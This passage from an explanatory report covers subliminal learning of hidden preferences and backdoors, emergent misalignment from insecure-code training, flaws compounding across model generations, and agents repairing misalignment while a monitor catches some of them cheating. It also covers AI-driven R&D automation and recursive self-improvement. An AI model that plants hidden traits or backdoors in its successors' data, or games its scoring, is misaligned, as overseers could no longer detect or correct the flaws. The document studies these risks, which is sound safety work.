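| Objective | The formula or code | Unintended behaviour that scores well, like the robot's marching on the spot |
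| Mistakes in code | The code and any error messages | A mistake that causes no error |

A script meant to keep training examples rated above 0.8 might contain `<` where it needs `>`. It would run without errors, and the new model would train on the rejected examples. A reviewer could find this mistake by reading the line or a sample of the data. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure will concentrate an agent's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

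### Preferences carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models, in these steps:

1. A language model called the teacher receives a standing instruction such as "You love cats."
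2. The teacher continues number sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

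The effect can be large. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after it. When the student's standing instruction called it ChatGPT during both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

The effect is also fragile. Students that were trained with Qwen's default instruction but tested with no instruction mentioned wolves at most 13.1% of the time. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect's size depended on the width of the matrices that LoRA trains, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer when all the weights were trained, though in a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

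### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. An invented model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why. Its output on number sequences depends on $a + b$. Its output on questions about animals depends on $b$ alone, and a higher $b$ makes "owl" more likely. Training the teacher to favour owls raises $b$ by 1, which also raises its output on number sequences by 1.

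A student that starts with the same weights and learns to copy the teacher's numbers raises $a$ and $b$ by half each. Its numbers then match the teacher's, and it also favours owls more. In a student from a different base model, the output on numbers might depend on $a - b$. Raising that output by 1 would raise $a$ and lower $b$, so this student would favour owls less.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Let $\Delta_T$ be a small change to the teacher's weights and $\Delta_S$ the student's first training step from the same starting point. If training reduces the squared difference between their outputs, then approximately

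$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2\big] \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J(x)$ describes how the output for input $x$ responds to small changes in the weights. A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. With different starting weights, the student has a different $J$, and the guarantee disappears.

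*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a small step near the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whole training runs on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The student learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give about 10%. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the meaningless outputs just as well.

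Tang and colleagues challenged the condition. They trained students on numbers from many different teachers and counted how often a student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
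| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually slight. These models were small, most with 160 million weights. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Generating data with another company's model may therefore reduce the risk without removing it.

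Scrambling the data is another possible defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurred, their Pythia models still showed 40% to 92% of the transfer. Testing the student for the teacher's known preference may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related preferences often rise more than the original one. Someone could also use this kind of transfer deliberately, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that it can pass on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only under certain conditions.

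### Preferences carried by scores

A student can pick up a preference from a judge without reading anything the judge has written. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge, a copy of the same model prompted or trained to favour one animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. Reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to write lists like those that scored higher than its other attempts. Kim and Choi repeated each run with a judge that favoured a second animal and compared the two students.

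The students' preferences moved towards their judges' animals in 17 of 46 valid settings. The effects were small. In the strongest case, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 18% between the two students, and the animals that students actually named hardly changed. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges, which is good evidence that the preferences were passed on through the scores.

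They then tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, students had moved towards the judge's preference in four of 12 settings and away from it in two. The researchers detected no transfer from larger judges or from judges in another model family. Changing the judge therefore looks like a useful precaution, although a different judge can still have its own obvious biases.

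### Narrow training with broad effects

A reviewer who sees a flaw in training data can still easily underestimate its effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect.

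*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3.1. The model completed one prompt with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but with "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code. Such answers were a minority. In the original study, they made up 20% of answers to a selected set of questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

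Safety tests that check only for refusals can miss the change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that an affected model may still refuse directly harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

The basic effect has held up in later work. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two generations of Qwen. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is and what causes it. One common explanation is that the model adopts an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation. They measured how close each question was to the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers afterwards, with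 an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could predict before training which questions are most at risk.

Models may become misaligned without training on harmful data. *Position* (2026) trained models on odd but harmless preferences, such as unpopular tastes in art and music. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of the models' coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another study that used deliberately bad code. Many kinds of unusual data may cause misalignment, or the test may also pick up other damage. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with lost ability. They also found that models with similar overall rates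 of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

### Three generations

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers. It writes training data for a second model, which writes data for a third, and so on. For each question, the current model writes two answers and a judge keeps one for training. If each new model reproduces exactly the share of flattery in its training data, the judge's choices determine how that share changes from one model to the next.

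| Judge's habit | Original model | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers flattery | 20% | 36% | 59% | 83% |
| Ignores flattery | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Prefers plain answers | 20% | 4% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

In the first row, a plain answer is kept only if both answers are plain, so the first generation's share of flattering answers is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The result also depends on how well each student copies the flaw. If students reproduce only half of the flattery in their data, the share falls slowly even with the first judge, to 18%, 16% and then 15%.

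In experiments, traits passed from model to model have mostly faded or persisted. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models using only numbers as training data. Every generation started from a fresh copy of the same base model. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Most of the loss came at the first step, and each later generation lost on average about a tenth of what remained. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because an unusually large amount of their data passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

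A flaw can also persist without appearing in a model's output. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instruction, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls, but they still measured the shift inside it on every prompt. Adding that shift to the unmodified base model made it mention owls.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested seven traits, including flattery and misalignment, using data that expressed them openly. When models learned from their predecessors' documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and growth usually made the writing less coherent. Traits grew reliably when each model instead started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original weights each time mostly prevented this growth.

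A flaw is most likely to grow when training keeps rewarding it and nobody resets the weights. Starting again from a clean model helps, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the data that every generation receives.

### Models that repair other models

A model can also pass on corrections in the same ways. It can write examples of honest answers as easily as flattering ones, and it can try many more remedies than a person has time for. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and compliance with some disguised harmful requests in other models. A much larger study followed in August.

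In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The problems included deception, flattery, invented facts, prompt injection and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, wrote a short paper describing a new method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions, and a monitor checked its code before training.

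A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. For each test it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

and combined the shares with a geometric mean. A method that achieved 60% on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero instead of 40%, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest test.

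The agents improved results on all ten problems, and each leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the selected methods did better than the untrained model in nearly every comparison. The post-run monitor flagged 2.4% of methods for cheating, but none of the reported winners was among them.

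Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The people had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas in total. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the people achieved 20%.

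This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their advantage is luck. The scoring also made it hard to succeed in a single attempt. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's other abilities and scored above zero, but an agent with the same result could try again. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

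A second experiment tested the human contribution more fairly. Thirty runs that started from a person's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Current agents may not need a human starting point for this kind of problem, although people had already defined the problems and chosen the tests.

The repairs reduced the models' ability to follow precise instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check on general abilities because the tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

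Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on a test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The result suggests a somewhat weaker model can help correct a stronger one, although the early version had already received some safety training and the search for training data used the same kind of test that produced the final score.

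All these repairs depended on tests that could detect the problem. A flaw that nobody has learned to measure is harder to fix, and a repair can seem to work when it hasn't. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that just 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment from a model trained on risky advice, and that the effect lasted through further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, further risky training brought the misalignment back.

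*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a larger repair. It trained a version of GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no harmful answers on the standard questions, but they returned on two of the eight questions when its instructions placed it in a coding context. Developers should therefore also test a repaired model in conditions similar to the training that caused the flaw.

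## Models that help to build their own successors

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 helped to make another of the company's models by writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. If each new model is better at this work than the last, progress in AI could become self-reinforcing. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor with no human help.

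The mathematician I. J. Good first stated the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, he argued, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a still better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good began with a machine that already surpasses people. The current version of the argument begins with models that do only part of the work:

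1. Models can do a growing share of the work of developing AI.
2. This speeds up development.
3. Faster development produces models that can do a still larger share.
4. Nothing else that development needs, such as computing power or good judgement about what to try, holds the process back.

### What the slow steps do to the whole

Suppose models make 80% of the work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 20 + 80/10 = 28 days, so the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share $f$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

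$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Gwern's limit on a process with a human reviewer is the case where everything except the review takes no time.

| Share of the work that models speed up | Whole, if that share is ten times faster | Whole, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
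| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A company could automate most of its research and see a moderate speed-up, then see a much larger one when models take over the last few percent of the work. The formula also assumes that the amount of work is fixed, but a company that can run experiments easily will probably run more of them.

### How much of the work models do

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged, or accepted, into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic traces merged lines to Claude where it can, but the tracing has gaps. Some of the remaining lines also come from ordinary software that generates code, so people probably wrote less than 20% of the total. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market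 launch, put Claude's share of contributions above 90% in September.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he said this was true within Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised that claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code across the company, and expected the share to reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's prediction. At 14 months, the share was over 80%.

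That part of the dispute is now settled, but Redwood Research's objection to the measure still applies, because nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in speed. If an engineer writes 100 useful lines a day and has Claude add 900 for charts that few people will look at, Claude has written 90% of the code, but the engineer's useful output has hardly changed. Redwood guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

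Code volume figures support this objection. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers typically merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. For the third quarter, Rai reports an average of more than 45 times the 2024 volume. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but a jump of that size within one quarter is far larger than any other measured change in the pace of Anthropic's work.

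In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

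To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If that model rates Claude too highly, the index is too high. The cut-off may also account for part of the steep rise, because a task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it adds its full weight to the 26%.

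Suppose the index measures shares of working time. If Claude sped up the 26% of work that it leads by a factor of ten and changed nothing else, all the work together would go only 1.3 times as fast. If it also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates, the work would go 2.2 times as fast. Claude's collaboration could therefore matter more at present than the tasks it leads.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). This figure includes time agents spent on dead ends. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

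OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at researchers' requests, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among tasks counted as successful that would have taken a person four to eight hours, people intervened at least once in more than half.

### Whether development has become faster

Some individual steps have become much faster. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

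This is good evidence that the models improved at the task, because the starting code and the checks stayed the same. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the speed-up does not translate into faster training in practice. Google's engineers had presumably already tuned the code that trains Gemini, and AlphaEvolve shortened that training by 1%.

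In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams about their work as a whole. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, staff using the strongest internal model put the figure at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

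Anthropic expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower. METR dismissed the October answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people had answered with little effort and that one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already recommended larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers.

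A more direct approach is to measure how quickly new models improve. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, its pace is 1.9 times the old one. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times the old pace. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7 times.

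METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first detailed outside check. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 people and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, employee surveys, and data on training compute and staffing. The team estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

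METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The disagreement with the Opus 5.5 card is smaller than it first appears, since METR's interval includes values well below 2. From all its evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

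Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that it also contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's own index. If progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

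METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. If the total speed-up is 1.9, AI alone accounts for about 1.7. This is compatible with the staff's own estimates, because doing 45% of the work twelve times faster, with the rest unchanged, also makes the whole 1.7 times faster. Separating the causes is hard because the company's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

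Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal but not to prevent it. Its assessment still deserves more weight than the other figures, which the companies produced about themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that Anthropic sells the product whose effects it is measuring. Anthropic also told investors in its stock-market filing that its internal use of Claude compounds its gains. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

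### Whether the gains build on one another

A company that works twice as fast as before has sped up, but its progress need not keep accelerating. This depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Let $s$ be the factor by which each improvement speeds up research, and $d$ the factor by which the next improvement of the same size needs more work. If one improvement takes time $T_n$, the next takes

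$$T_{n+1} = \frac{d}{s}\,T_n .$$

Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each one makes research 1.5 times faster. If each new improvement needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each needs 1.8 times as much, they take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

Taken literally, the first case leads to infinitely many improvements within 60 months, so the pattern has to break down at some point. The bottleneck calculation shows one way it could. If people keep 20% of the original work and do it no faster than before, the whole process can never become more than 5 times faster. Four improvements of 1.5 times each would require a speedup of 5.06 times. The loop can continue only if models keep taking over the work that people still do.

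The evidence on this is thin. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 cover overlapping periods and differ partly because the later ones include newer models, so they are not three separate measurements of a growing speed. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. This supports the second premise, that AI speeds up development, more than the third, because it does not establish how much harder the next improvement will be.

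Forecasts that assume the loop will continue can have very short timelines. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a rise that Anthropic has so far reported over only six months, on a measure it calls a prototype. The last tasks to be automated may also be the hardest. CSET concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to rule out or to detect in advance.

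### Computing power

Researchers have to test new ideas by running experiments on chips, which takes time however quickly someone writes the code. Suppose an idea needs three days of human work and seven days of computing. If models did the human work instantly, the idea would take seven days instead of ten, only about 1.4 times as fast.

OpenAI says computing power is a limit that may matter more as others disappear. In August 2026, its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

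In August, after OpenAI placed new security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. This suggests that chips are scarce, since researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

Some improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolds, need little computing power. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that many ways of getting more out of an existing model depend mainly on new ideas from researchers, so progress on them could speed up a great deal without many more chips. Models can also get more out of each chip by speeding up training code, as in Anthropic's test, though these gains shrink as the code approaches the limits of the hardware.

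METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. The supply of chips still matters. If it kept growing at its old rate, it contributed to progress without accelerating it, and progress could slow if that growth stopped.

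### Research judgement

Staff at both companies still choose which problems to work on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of what its agents wrote, even though the use of agents had increased in every category of research work during 2026.

Anthropic tried to measure models' research judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

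The test favoured the models because it used only moments when the researcher's choice could have been improved. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results are consistent with a model that can often correct a session that has gone wrong but would usually make a good one worse if it took over. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, provided the judge does not favour newer Claude models over older ones.

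Models have done very well on whole research projects with a clear score. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

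Solving a problem that people chose does not show that a model can choose problems well. If progress depends mostly on choosing the right problems, a model that lacks this judgement could help researchers but could not drive progress on its own.

Anthropic replies that most progress does not depend on brilliant ideas. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while major new ideas arrive years apart. If choosing the direction is only 5% of the work and models do the rest instantly, development could become 20 times faster. However, this assumes that the amount of human work stays the same. If models run ten times as many experiments, someone has to choose among many more ideas and decide which results to trust.

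### People who check the work

This growth in supervision has begun. Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become a bottleneck. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an internal Anthropic study published in October found that setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that on some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week.

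The same study found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. In a ten-hour session, removing the waits would save eight hours, while even an infinitely fast agent would save only two. Employees can make up for some of the waiting by running several agents at once, but companies still have a strong reason to let agents continue without approval.

Models already do much of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A separate system monitors agents' actions. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

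These checks matter more when models help build the next model, because the successor can inherit flaws that a reviewer from the same family shares. According to Anthropic, one possible outcome is that misalignment, which is rare in today's models, becomes more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors.
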